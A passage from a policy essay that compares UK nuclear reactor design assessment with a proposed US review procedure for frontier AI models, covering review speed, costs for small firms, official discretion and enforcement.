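Most of that time goes into reviewing an entire power station. For the AP1000, ONR assessed 3,300 documents and asked 2,003 questions. Keeping a list of open issues adds little time, and ONR closed all 31 EPR issues within a year of publishing the interim confirmation. A single claim about an AI model can move through review much faster, as the invented dates illustrate.

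This reply works for claims that a developer can settle in days, but not for a biological claim that needs a laboratory trial. Passing that issue on to the model's successor preserves the question but doesn't answer it. ONR also finds that reviews go fastest when the design is stable and all the documents are ready at the start. An AI developer that is still adjusting its model and safeguards in the week before launch can't provide a stable design or a complete set of documents.

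### Can small firms afford it?

EDF and Areva paid about £32 million for ONR's work on the EPR, including £7.5 million for the closing phase. According to slides on the site of IRPA, an international association for radiation protection, the regulators' charges come to about £25 million per reactor up to the interim confirmation. ONR warns applicants that their own costs will be significantly higher than its charges.

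*Certified Safe* calls the burden on small firms a "shallow" problem, meaning one that is readily solvable. Its licensing scheme would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a company that can pay for such a training run can probably pay for a review. Smaller organisations might get subsidies. In the intrusion example, the extra evidence is 89 automated runs, which would cost very little compared with training.

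The weak point is the computing threshold that triggers review. *Certified Safe* itself treats the threshold's declining effectiveness as a deep problem, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. De Mooy adds that fine-tuning and other methods that need little computing can change what a model can do without exceeding the threshold. A small firm that adapts an open model might therefore escape review even if its product is dangerous. If the government lowers the threshold to catch it, the firm may face tests that it can't afford. Public test sets and shared testing facilities would help, but they would need funding.

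### Could officials misuse it?

De Mooy worries most that the American framework leaves too much to discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. About 100 organizations had access to restricted models by August 2026, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. An open claim gives officials an excuse to favor one company over another, because the evidence doesn't settle the decision.

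The procedure limits this by requiring officials to choose from a closed list, give reasons, and state in advance what evidence would end the restriction. De Mooy also wants annual statistics on how many reviews took place, how long they took and how they ended, along with a public log of waivers and extensions. If the reviewing body stopped reporting, it would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated lapses could send the scheme back to lawmakers for renewal. With these records, outsiders could notice if one company's claims always stayed open longer than another's.

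None of this stops an official who wants to delay a model and is willing to write a plausible reason. The official can set a very demanding test and, in cybersecurity, classify the explanation. Limiting reviewers to one request per claim would prevent endless demands, but it would also keep honest reviewers from asking about a new problem they discover halfway through. Independent appeal is probably the best protection, but a second agency under the same president may not be independent enough. A court would be independent enough but would usually take longer than the few weeks the procedure allows.

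### What if nobody can refuse?

Generic Design Assessment (GDA) is voluntary and its results are not legally binding. Some companies now skip it and apply directly for a site licence. Companies that use GDA still have reason to resolve open issues there, because the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) controls the licence and can set legally binding "hold points", including one before safety-related construction. A company that ignores an open issue in GDA will face the same question later, when ONR can stop it from proceeding.

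The American review of AI models under Executive Order 14409 has no such later stage, so the limits on use and the expiry date would only be requests. The government could still use export controls, as it did with Fable 5, but they are a blunt way to enforce a deadline for 89 test runs.

A public list of open claims would still have some value. De Mooy points out that companies may take part in the review partly to be able to say their models completed it successfully. A notice that Cyber-01 is still open would make that harder to say, and customers, insurers and courts could use the notice. But days after the President signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments, so the list would first need a publisher.

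Publicity could also drive companies away. A developer that expects an awkward notice can decline to take part, and its model then reaches the market with no list. A developer could adopt the procedure itself, with its board deciding and an outside auditor keeping the list, but the April 12 deadline would then bind the company only as long as the board was willing to enforce it. To bind an unwilling company, a legislature would have to give someone the power to refuse.
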